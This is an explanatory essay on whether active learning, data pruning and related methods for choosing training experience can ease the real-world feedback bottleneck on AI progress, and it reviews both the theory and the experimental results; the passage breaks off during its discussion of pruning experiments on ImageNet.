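# Can selective learning from rare informative experience weaken the real-world feedback bottleneck?

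## What is the real-world feedback bottleneck?

The real-world feedback bottleneck is the claim that when a machine-learning system learns by trial and error in the real world, it can learn no faster than the results of its trials arrive, however capable it is and however much computing power it has. In a board game, the computer works out the result itself, so the system can play millions of games unattended. When the result depends on a patient's body, a busy road junction or a customer's mood, somebody has to carry out the trial in the world and wait for the outcome.

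People disagree a lot about how tight the limit is. If it is tight, AI should advance slowly in medicine, engineering or government even while it advances quickly in games and mathematics, and any dangerous capability that depends on practical experience should come slowly too. Choosing experience better might loosen the limit, because a system that learns more from each trial needs fewer of them. Selective learning is an umbrella term for choosing which experience to seek, measure, keep or study again.

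### The chess program and the car

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, illustrate the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human within a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a seemingly similar loop, but they needed over two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data that engineers used to improve the software again.

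Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much developers could scale up each iteration of the feedback loop relative to the previous one. AlphaZero could lose a million games without hurting anyone, but putting a million half-trained cars on the road to learn from their crashes would endanger people.

The bottleneck is a claim about learning, and it is narrower than the argument of their essay. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, largely because firms, laws and habits change slowly. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a finished diagnostic system, that delays the system's use but not its learning, unless the system has to be in use to learn more. Second Thoughts interprets much of their argument as depending on this exception, since each improvement has to wait until people have widely deployed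 the previous version.

### Four versions of the argument

People who invoke the bottleneck mean at least four different things by it, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the volume version of the bottleneck, a learner needs more trials than anyone can supply. Narayanan and Kapoor support this version well with an argument from tacit knowledge. Nobody has written down much of what an organisation knows, so a model has to learn it by trying things there. They infer that the loop of trial and improvement will have to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation, while privacy worries and data-protection rules keep organisations from pooling what their systems learn. A scheduling system that has learned the unwritten rules of one hospital's operating theatres would have to start partly afresh at the next. In 2026 this version became part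 of a dispute over AI that improves AI. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* took seriously the possibility that the shortage could slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered the objection that training would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, and concluded that such shortages would slow the process without stopping it. The purest form of the disputed scenario is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates without new hardware.

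In the latency version of the bottleneck, trials may be plentiful, but their results arrive late. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case early, in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). Kelly argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. In Kelly's view, simulation does not remove the delay, because researchers still have to test the simulation against the real cell at the cell's own pace. Kelly was responding to a scenario then in circulation, in which a superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours, e-mails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the proteins for a working nanodevice. "Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it.

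One item in that scenario has since largely come true. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by computation alone, in minutes, but it was trained on a public archive of structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. Its development did not have to include those decades because the experiments had already been done.

Rarity is a separate difficulty, because a system can gather enormous amounts of ordinary experience and still lack the few cases that would change what it does. A rare informative event is an infrequent event that would alter the learner's behaviour much more than a typical one. Driving is the usual example. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that developers of complex models struggle to anticipate every condition of use during testing. They cite the early Bing chatbot "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations,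 apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. *Lab vs. Life* adds the self-driving taxis that filled a parking lot and honked at one another through the night. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals but had a different problem. One of its training inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, a flaw in the data that more rare cases would not have fixed.

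Finally, society will not allow some experiments that would be quick and informative. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limit matters most where AI has to go beyond what people already know, because new knowledge in medicine or economics tends to require experiments on people or organisations. For example, no government would let a learning system set tax rates at random in forty regions to see what happens. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" permit experiments for AI development to scale up rapidly. The words in brackets make the claim partly a recommendation, and it would fail if governments chose otherwise. It may also fail for attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, and presumably an attacker could also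 experiment without permission.

The self-driving car example involves all four at once, which is partly why it is persuasive. But this also makes it hard to tell from the example which remedy would help.

### How hard are the limits?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the intelligence explosion more generally. His *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) traces the idea to a misunderstanding of what intelligence is and of how self-improving systems behave. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that self-improvement is real, but no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. Applied to science, this means that if thinking becomes abundant, experiments become the scarce resource. The argument seems right, but it does not settle how narrow the next bottleneck will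 be or how long people would take to widen it.

For that one has to look at particular fields, and the most detailed attempt comes from someone who expects very fast progress. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, then lists what would still hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. The entry on data makes the same point that Kelly had made with colliders in 2008. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. (Unpredictability is an odd one out,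 since in a chaotic system like the weather more feedback buys very little.)

Amodei estimates that such an AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He thinks the bottleneck makes a hundred years of progress in a single year very unlikely, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He finds a tenfold speed-up plausible because many important discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel, and because several could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, a delay caused by missing the idea rather than by slow experiments. This example supports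 his argument, but his list consists of successes picked after the fact. It leaves out ideas that looked just as good beforehand and failed in the first animal, which researchers could only have discovered by running the experiment.

The disagreement is clearest over clinical trials. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) uses them as the standard example of a limit outside the AI system, because they often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Amodei thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, and attributes most of the slowness to drugs that barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to distinguish the benefit from chance, whereas a drug with a large effect would show it quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

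Amodei is right that the size of a trial depends on the size of the effect. In a simple comparison of two groups, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. But the vaccines were a favourable case, because participants in a pandemic are exposed to the virus within weeks, so results come quickly. A drug against ageing would take much longer to test because ageing plays out over decades, and Amodei accepts that progress there probably depends on finding an early biological sign that can reliably substitute for the final result. The figure of 10 to 15 years therefore reflects weak drugs and present institutions, while the figure of one year assumes strong drugs and better institutions.

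Readers have criticized Amodei's essay from both sides. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress because it treats human failings and legal and institutional constraints as more binding than Amodei does, which is the permission version of the bottleneck. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader wondered how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of these limits. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that intelligence will find ways around many of them in the long run, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

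None of these authors has changed sides since. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to the dangers of AI, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) holds that many limits on AI systems are, and ought to be, external to those systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The 2026 keynote repeats this but adds that the framework is right unless and until some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through self-improvement. Kelly has moved the most. *Three Modes of Cognition*, written in February 2026, says that language models already far exceed people in knowledge from books but lack a sense of the physical world and the ability to go on learning. A user can correct a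 model again and again, but the correction is gone by the next conversation. This differs from Kelly's complaint in 2008, because faster experiments would not help a learner that forgets their results.

Kelly, Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about less than the titles of their work suggest. They all accept that some experiments take time that no amount of thinking can remove. They disagree about how many experiments must be done in sequence to reach a goal, and how many society will allow to run in parallel. Simple arithmetic shows how these two numbers combine.

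### Five costs

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a compound that kills a certain kind of tumour cell. An *interaction* is one trial in the world, here one dish of cells treated with one compound. (A mile driven or a robot's single attempt to grasp a cup would also count.) A *measured outcome*, which machine-learning researchers call a label, is the answer for one case, here the share of cells that died. Interactions and measured outcomes often come in pairs, but one can take much more time or money than the other. If treating a dish takes a minute and examining it takes an hour, the technicians may well treat 600 dishes and examine only 100.

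*Latency* is the time between trying something and learning the result, such as the weeks the cells take to respond. A *round* is one cycle in which the laboratory chooses a batch of compounds, tests them in parallel and sees the results before choosing the next batch. *Computation* is the work computers do, such as training a model on the results and ranking the untested compounds.

Trials that run entirely inside a computer count as computation. For example, a company may train a language model by trial and error on programming tasks, using a program that automatically checks whether the code works. Each complete attempt at a task is called a *rollout*. Rollouts use processor time and electricity, but they don't require waiting for a process outside the computer, such as cell division.

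*Sample efficiency* is how much a system learns per interaction or per measured outcome, and it helps to specify which. It can rise while the amount the system learns per month falls, or vice versa.

### A formula for elapsed time

A rough model needs four numbers:

**T ≈ r × L + N / ρ**

T is the total elapsed time, r is the number of rounds, and L is the latency of each round. N is the total number of interactions across all rounds, and ρ (rho) is the number of interactions the laboratory can collect per unit of time. In each round, technicians set up a batch, which takes the batch size divided by ρ, and then wait L after the last dish for its result. Over the whole project, the batches add up to N, so setup takes N/ρ, and the waits add up to r × L.

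In this invented example, the laboratory tests 600 compounds in three rounds, sets up 100 dishes a week, one per compound, and waits four weeks for each round's results. Waiting takes 3 × 4 = 12 weeks and setup takes 600 / 100 = 6 weeks, for a total of 18 weeks. The table shows the effects of different changes.

| Plan | r | L (weeks) | N | ρ (per week) | T (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 | 4 | 600 | 100 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
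| Half the tests, same rounds | 3 | 4 | 300 | 100 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Half the tests, more rounds | 6 | 4 | 300 | 100 | 24 + 3 = 27 |
| Twice the equipment | 3 | 4 | 600 | 200 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Results after one week | 3 | 1 | 600 | 100 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

Cutting the tests by half saves three weeks out of eighteen, the same as adding a second set of equipment. Even perfect selection that cut N almost to zero would leave the 12 weeks of waiting, so with these figures it could speed up the project by a factor of 1.5 at most. The plan with six rounds takes longer than the original, although it uses half as many dishes. This can easily happen in practice, because a learner that chooses each test based on earlier results has to wait for those results, and the waiting can reduce how much it learns per week even though it learns more from each experience.

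Each version of the bottleneck argument corresponds to one or more terms in the formula. Volume is a large N or a small ρ. Latency is L, and its effect depends on r. Rarity increases N. If an event occurs with probability p in each interaction and the learner needs k examples of it, N is about k / p. Fifty examples of something that happens once in 10,000 interactions would take about half a million interactions, almost all of them without the event. Permission limits ρ or, where a regulator has to approve every stage, lengthens L. AlphaZero needed an N in the millions, but its ρ was enormous and its latency negligible, so the total time was a matter of hours. In Amodei's reasoning about biology, r is irreducible, L is hard to shorten, and "massive parallelism" is a very large ρ.

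The model is crude. It treats every result as equally slow and assumes that one round ends before the next begins, while a real laboratory would often start new dishes as old results arrive. It leaves out money. It also leaves out computation, assuming that computers work quickly compared with cells or patients. Where they do not, their running time between rounds counts as part of L. Where measuring is the slow step, N and ρ should count measured outcomes. The formula also takes N and r as given, but the question about selective learning is how far choosing experience well can reduce them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a general answer. They suspect that no single algorithm will make learning sample-efficient in every context, and note that language models already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

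### Three ways of choosing experience

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases to have measured, typically those for which its predictions are least certain. The laboratory's model might select the 50 compounds with the least certain predicted effects from 10,000 untested ones, whereas a technician without the model would pick 50 at random.

*Data pruning* means discarding part of an already collected dataset, such as near-duplicate examples, before or during training. The goal is to train the model on less data with little loss in what it learns.

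*Prioritized replay* means storing past experience and training more often on the parts that seem most informative, commonly those where the learner's prediction was most wrong. A robot that dropped a cup once can then train on that failure hundreds of times.

Active learning, data pruning and prioritized replay are all meant to get more learning from less data. Active learning selects which measurements to make, while data pruning and prioritized replay select from experience already collected. To weaken the bottleneck, a method must reduce r × L, the time spent waiting for answers, or N / ρ, the time spent collecting them. A method that reduces neither may still save a lot of computation, but it won't shorten the time needed to get real-world feedback.

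## How many measurements can a learner save by choosing what to ask?

In the simplest textbook problem for active learning, a learner can learn as much from 12 well-chosen measurements as from 3,000 random ones. In recent tests on images and text, the saving is usually far smaller, and choosing at random sometimes works just as well.

### Choosing the next case

The most common form of active learning starts with a pool of available cases whose outcomes nobody has measured, such as untested compounds or unsorted web pages. A model trained on the few outcomes known so far scores each case by estimating how much its outcome would improve the model. Developers get the outcome for the highest-scoring case or batch, retrain the model, and rescore the remaining cases, repeating the cycle until the budget runs out. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, points out that the outcomes can come from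 a human expert, a computer simulation or nature, in which case each query is a scientific experiment. Most published tests only simulate this process. Researchers hide the labels in an already labelled dataset and reveal each one when the algorithm queries it.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the cases the model is least sure about. If the model gives one compound a 51% chance of killing the tumour cells and another a 99% chance, it will probably learn more from testing the first. *Query by committee* trains several models on the same outcomes and picks the cases on which they disagree most. If the models split evenly over a compound, testing it will show that about half of them were wrong.

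Both methods can waste measurements when they select in batches. The hundred most uncertain compounds may be near copies of one another, so testing the other 99 would add little after the first result. *Diversity-based* methods avoid this by spreading the batch across the pool, for example by grouping similar cases and taking one from each group. Many current methods combine diversity with uncertainty.

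Azeemi, Qazi and Raza (2026) note in *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* that scoring a large pool in every round takes a lot of computation and keeps the experts waiting for their next batch. They first shrank the pool with a quick filter, which cut the total time by up to 74% compared with slower filters that rely on a large language model.

### Twelve measurements instead of 3,000

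Suppose seedlings die when the salt concentration of the soil exceeds some unknown limit. Measuring the salt concentration of a soil sample takes seconds, but finding out whether a seedling survives in it takes weeks. A learner wants to choose a cut-off and be 95% confident that it misclassifies at most one soil sample in 1,000.

A simple passive learner plants seedlings in randomly chosen samples and puts the cut-off at the lowest concentration that killed one. It makes mistakes only on samples between the true limit and this cut-off. To misjudge at most one sample in a thousand, it must test at least one sample in the band just above the true limit that contains a thousandth of all samples. The chance that n random samples all miss the band is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−0.001n). This falls to 5% when n = ln 20 / 0.001, which is about 3,000.

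An active learner can collect the same 3,000 samples, read their salt concentrations and sort them from least to most salty. It then looks for the limit, the least salty sample that kills seedlings, by planting one seedling in the middle sample. If the seedling dies, the limit is in the lower half, and if it survives, the limit is in the upper half. Each test halves the remaining range, so twelve tests are enough, because 2¹² is 4,096. The passive learner uses 3,000 tests to find the same limit with the same guarantee.

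The advantage grows with the accuracy required. For one error in 10,000, the passive learner needs about 30,000 measurements and the active learner about 15. The passive learner's total grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while the active learner's grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, which researchers call an exponential saving.

The active learner measures fewer outcomes but has to observe just as many cases, so somebody still has to collect the 3,000 soil samples. That tradeoff is very good for seedlings, but a self-driving car has to drive a mile before anyone can decide whether to examine that mile more closely. The active learner also has to run its twelve tests one after another, whereas the passive learner could plant all 3,000 seedlings on the same day.

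### When the exponential saving holds

A small change to the problem removes most of the saving. Suppose seedlings die only in a band of acidity that covers a thousandth of all soil samples. A surviving seedling reveals very little about where the band is, so the learner may have to test about a thousand samples before a seedling dies. After that, it can use binary search to find the band's two edges. Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that many natural problems resemble the band more than the cut-off, and that in the worst case active learning needs about as many measurements as passive learning.

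The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how favourable a problem is. Let h\* be the best available rule for classifying cases and h any other rule under consideration. Langford and Schapire (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, give the definition in a form equivalent to this:

**θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(x : h(x) ≠ h\*(x) for some h with P(h ≠ h\*) ≤ r) / r**

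The coefficient θ is defined using all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a fraction r of cases. For each r, the ratio is the share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from the best, divided by r. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all r.

For the salt limit, rules that differ from the best rule on at most a fraction r of samples have a cut-off slightly too high or too low. The samples in dispute make up at most 2r of the total, so θ is 2. For the acidity band, a rule that puts a band of the same width in entirely the wrong place differs from the true rule on only 0.002 of samples. Such bands can lie anywhere on the scale, so every sample is in dispute and θ is at least 500.

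When θ is small, disputed cases become scarce as the learner improves, and the learner can concentrate its measurements on them. One of the oldest methods, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, measures a case only if two rules that fit all the outcomes so far disagree about it. If the measurements contain no errors, the number needed grows roughly with θ × log(1/ε).

The coefficient depends on which cases occur and which rule is true. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, proved that its worst-case value equals a simpler quantity, the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of cases where, for some starting rule, each case has another rule that changes the answer on that case and no other in the set. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and unlimited for bands.

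The pessimistic results assume that the learner must verify that it has found a good rule. Hanneke recounts a 2010 proof by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that, without this requirement, active learning eventually beats passive learning on essentially every noise-free problem. Whether that helps depends on the application, since somebody deploying a medical system, for instance, would usually want the verification too.

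### What noisy answers do to the saving

Real measurements are sometimes wrong or inconsistent. A weak seedling may die in good soil, and one such death early in a binary search permanently confines the learner to the wrong half of the range. How many measurements the learner still saves depends on where the errors occur.

Under *bounded noise*, the chance of a wrong answer in every case stays below a fixed level that is less than one half. If that level is 10%, the learner can test seven nearly identical samples at each step and follow the majority. The saving is still exponential, though the search takes 84 tests instead of 12 and has about a 3% risk of at least one wrong turn.

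*Tsybakov noise*, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, allows answers close to the boundary to be almost coin flips. Salt tolerance probably works like this, since some seedlings will survive just above the limit and others will die just below it. An active learner heads straight for these cases, where each answer carries the least information. The condition limits the damage by requiring that any rule nearly as accurate as the best one also gives nearly the same answers:

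**P(h ≠ h\*) ≤ ζ × (err(h) − err(h\*))^ω**

Here err is a rule's error rate, ζ is a constant and ω lies between 0 and 1, with larger values more favourable. Hanneke and Yang proved that active learning needs fewer measurements than passive learning in the worst case for every class of rules of limited complexity, except when ω is at the extremes of its range. Earlier work had not established whether this was always possible.

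*Arbitrary noise* puts no restriction on where the errors fall. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that if a guarantee depends only on the overall noise rate, active learning can reduce the number of measurements by no more than a constant factor. Suppose, as an extreme case, that seedlings die either 49% or 51% of the time in every disputed soil, and the learner has to find out which. That takes thousands of tests, and choosing which soils to test doesn't reduce the number because they are all equally informative.

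The table compares how the number of measurements grows for a simple cut-off, leaving out constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors. With noise, ε is the permitted error above the best rule's own error rate, ν.

| Noise | Random choice | Active learning | Both at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/ε | log₂(1/ε) | 1,000 and 10 |
| Bounded | 1/ε | log₂(1/ε) | 1,000 and 10, each times a constant |
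| Tsybakov, ω = 0.5 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε | 32,000 and 1,000 |
| Arbitrary, ν = 0.1 | ν/ε² | ν²/ε² | 100,000 and 10,000 |

In the last row the saving is tenfold, and it stays tenfold no matter how accurate the learner must be. Langford and Schapire's algorithm works with any kind of noise, and its guarantee shows the same difficulty. The main term in its limit on queries is 4 × θ × e × n, where n is the number of cases seen and e is the share of all cases that are still in dispute and that even the best rule gets wrong. If θ is 2 and e stays at 5%, the guarantee allows queries on 40% of all cases. This is an upper limit. In simulations, algorithms of this family typically beat passive learning, by a margin that depended on careful tuning.

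This is discouraging for the prospect of weakening the feedback bottleneck, because patients and customers give much noisier answers than a chess program. The fields with the slowest and most expensive measurements may often be those where theory predicts the smallest savings from choosing what to ask.

### Google's 10,000-fold reduction

Some industry results look much better than the theory of noisy answers would suggest. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains language models to recognise ads that break its rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in its traffic are clickbait, so a random sample contains almost only harmless ones.

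In Google's method, a language model given only a written description of clickbait first sorts ads into clickbait and non-clickbait. Software then groups similar ads within each category and looks where groups from the two categories overlap to find pairs of very similar ads that the model labeled differently. Human experts judge these pairs. Developers train the model on some of the judgments, test it on the rest and repeat the process.

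Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small versions of Google's Gemini model, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the baseline, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdworker labels, around 95% of them "harmless". The new method used 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples, collected over five or six rounds. The table gives the results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

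| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model with experts, crowdworkers' labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model with experts, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model with experts, crowdworkers' labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model with experts, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

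With a few hundred labels, the smaller model did about as well as it did with 100,000, and the larger one did much better. The experiments therefore reduced the number of labels 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure is for larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no label counts or scores.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from selection. The new method changed both the choice of ads and the people who judged them, and Krause and Chang report no test in which experts labelled randomly chosen ads. Label quality clearly mattered a lot. The crowdworkers often disagreed with the experts, and Krause and Chang found that their method reliably beat crowdsourced data only when the labels had a kappa above 0.8.

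About 40% of the selected examples broke the rules, compared with 5% of the crowdworkers' examples. Counting only the rule-breaking ads, the training data shrank from about 5,000 examples to between 100 and 180, a 30- to 50-fold reduction. The search saved the experts a great deal of work, because they would have had to read at least 10,000 random ads to find 100 pieces of clickbait. However, a much simpler method might have saved nearly as much, such as using the untrained model to flag likely clickbait and picking from those ads at random.

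### How much is left after a fair comparison

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on medical scans in *nnActive*. The task was to mark organs and tumours in three-dimensional images that are mostly irrelevant background. In more than 7,500 training runs on four datasets, all the active learning methods beat plain random choice. The researchers then steered two thirds of the random selections towards regions that contained something to mark. No active method reliably beat this improved random choice, and only one, a form of uncertainty sampling, won slightly more often than it lost. Much of the apparent benefit of active learning had come from avoiding empty background.

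The results also varied between datasets. Active learning helped with kidney tumours and with the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, but not with abdominal scans showing 15 organs, probably because the methods kept selecting the same few structures. *nnActive* trained its models from scratch, so it cannot show how much selection helps a model already trained on broad data. A follow-up, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), proposes a new method and tests it against the same improved random choice.

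A pretrained model's knowledge can matter more for finding rare classes than the rule for choosing queries. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) used such a model's predictions to guide selection on a deliberately unbalanced set of photographs with unreliable labels. The approach beat a classic active learning method by a large margin, and it did worse with a weaker pretrained model. Google's method relied on similar knowledge to sort the ads into piles.

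With balanced data there are no rare classes to find, and the gains from active learning are small. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) tested seven active learning methods on three image datasets. Active learning alone improved accuracy by 1 to 4% over random choice. Pretraining and data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, improved it by up to 60% with randomly chosen labels. The best active methods still added a little to both. Differences this small are hard to measure reliably. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported accuracy of random choice varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings. Werner and colleagues repeated every experiment 20 times, which makes their small gains more believable than most.

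Selection can also add little when the learner is already pretrained. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers, with an AI judge marking the better answer in each pair. Picking pairs by uncertainty had no consistent advantage over picking them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed, and that their answers were varied enough for a random pair to be informative. Selection did protect one of the weakest models, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs. The researchers tested only one selection method, and much larger models might behave differently.

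The opposite problem, a *cold start*, arises when the learner has so few outcomes that its uncertainty estimates are unreliable. *MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for choosing which medical images to label first, using 14 pretrained models to judge which images were similar. Most of these models helped, but random choice remained competitive on all seven datasets and beat some of the selection methods. Nearly every method could beat random choice with the right pretrained model, but a hospital would not know in advance which model that was.

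The best way to choose also changes as outcomes accumulate. In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) found that on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, choosing typical images worked best for roughly the first 5,000 labels. Methods that spread their choices widely did best from then until about 25,000 labels, and uncertainty sampling did best after that. These changes came earlier with pretraining. This fits experiments by Bengar and colleagues, cited in *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026), in which active learning added little to a pretrained model when labels were very scarce but helped when there were more.

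Accuracy often rises slowly as data accumulates, so a small gain in accuracy can mean a useful saving in measurements. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) measured the saving directly, in a setting where a large model wrote training examples for a small one. Random choice needed 33 to 100% more examples to match the best selection methods, so those methods saved between a quarter and a half of the examples. Even the larger saving would shorten the laboratory's 18-week project by only three weeks.

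A laboratory would also struggle to find out beforehand which method suits its problem. To compare five methods, it would have to make a set of measurements for each, and so make more measurements than it hoped to save. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed language researchers, who still named uncertain cost savings as a main obstacle to using active learning, as their colleagues had more than 15 years earlier. The validation paradox may be one reason for this.

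## Does discarding redundant data save experience or only computation?

Discarding redundant data mostly saves computation, because somebody has usually already collected the examples and measured their outcomes. But the best-known result on data pruning suggests that a model's errors could fall exponentially as its dataset grows, which seems to be a much larger benefit.

### From a power law to an exponential

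When developers train a neural network on more data, its error usually falls as a *power law*:

**error ∝ P^(−ν)**

P is the number of examples and ν is a constant, often well below 1. Multiplying the data by ten always divides the error by the same factor, which can be small. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) describe a model that needs ten times as much data to cut its error from 3% to 2%. They took this as a sign that most of the extra examples are redundant, and worked out how fast the error could fall if developers kept only the useful ones.

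Their theory concerns the perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum is positive. In the *teacher-student* version of the problem, a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights supplies the correct answers for P random examples, and a "student" perceptron learns the teacher's rule from them. The ratio α_tot = P / N is the number of examples collected per weight. If the developer keeps a fraction f of them, the student trains on α_prune = f × α_tot examples per weight.

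To decide what to keep, the developer first trains a rough "probe" student for a short time and computes a *margin* for each example:

**m = y × (J · x)**

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer (+1 or −1) and J is the probe's weights. An example with a large margin is easy, because the probe gets it right and it lies far from the probe's boundary between the two answers, while one with a small margin is hard, because it lies close to the boundary or on the wrong side. The developer keeps the hardest examples and trains a new student on them from scratch.

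With randomly chosen examples, the error is proportional to 1/α, so a tenfold reduction in error takes ten times as much data. Each new example adds less information than the one before because the student already gets most of them right. Examples near the boundary stay informative, so with ideal pruning the information per example levels off at about 1.4 bits instead of approaching zero, and the error falls at least exponentially as α_prune grows.

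This works only if the developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of the data as the original collection grows. At any fixed fraction, the error falls exponentially at first and then goes back to falling as 1/α. Keeping the hardest fifth of every collection, for example, gives no lasting improvement in how fast the error falls.

### Who collected the discarded examples?

The exponential curve measures progress against the data kept, which leaves out most of the data somebody had to collect. This can be misleading. In the salt problem, the passive learner's cut-off depended on only one of its 3,000 seedlings, the dead one in the least salty soil, so it could discard the other 2,999 without changing the cut-off. If it planted 30,000 seedlings, its error would be about ten times smaller, and it would still need to keep only one. The error would fall with no increase in the data kept, but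 somebody would still have to plant all 30,000 seedlings, because nobody could tell which one mattered until the results were in.

The same is true of the perceptron. Selecting from a collection cannot add information about the teacher, and with random inputs even the best possible student's error falls only as 1/α_tot. Halving the error therefore takes a collection twice as large, whichever part of it the student trains on. Even if each halving adds only a fixed number of examples to the training set, the collection must still double each time. In the formula for elapsed time, N is the amount of data the laboratory collects, so pruning does not reduce it.

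A probe could avoid this if its knowledge came from somewhere else. The theory's best curve assumes such a probe, which ranks examples by the teacher's own weights, the very thing the student is supposed to discover. Sorscher and colleagues also analysed imperfect probes, measuring their quality by the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's. With plenty of data and a probe at 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the collection brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A probe at 10 degrees classifies about 94% of random inputs correctly, so aggressive pruning requires a model that has already learned most of the rule.

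The theory's second result has received less attention but bears more directly on the feedback bottleneck. When α_tot is small, keeping the hardest examples works worse than keeping random ones, and the developer should keep the easiest. Easy examples give the student a rough outline of the rule, and without that outline, the detail in hard examples does more harm than good. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image-recognition network on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

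A learner limited by slow feedback has little data, almost by definition, so it has little reason to discard any. If it must discard some, the theory implies that it should not favour difficult cases when choosing what to keep. This also suggests some caution about rare informative events. For example, a robot that can barely grasp a cup may learn less from its strangest failure than from another ordinary attempt.

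### Experiments on photographs

The savings on real images were useful but much smaller than in the theory's best case. Sorscher and colleagues tested ten methods of scoring examples on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the best methods, a network trained on 80% of the photographs did about as well as one trained on all of them. Most of the methods did worse, including several that had worked on smaller collections. ImageNet may be an unusually hard case, since its creators had already removed many uninformative pictures.

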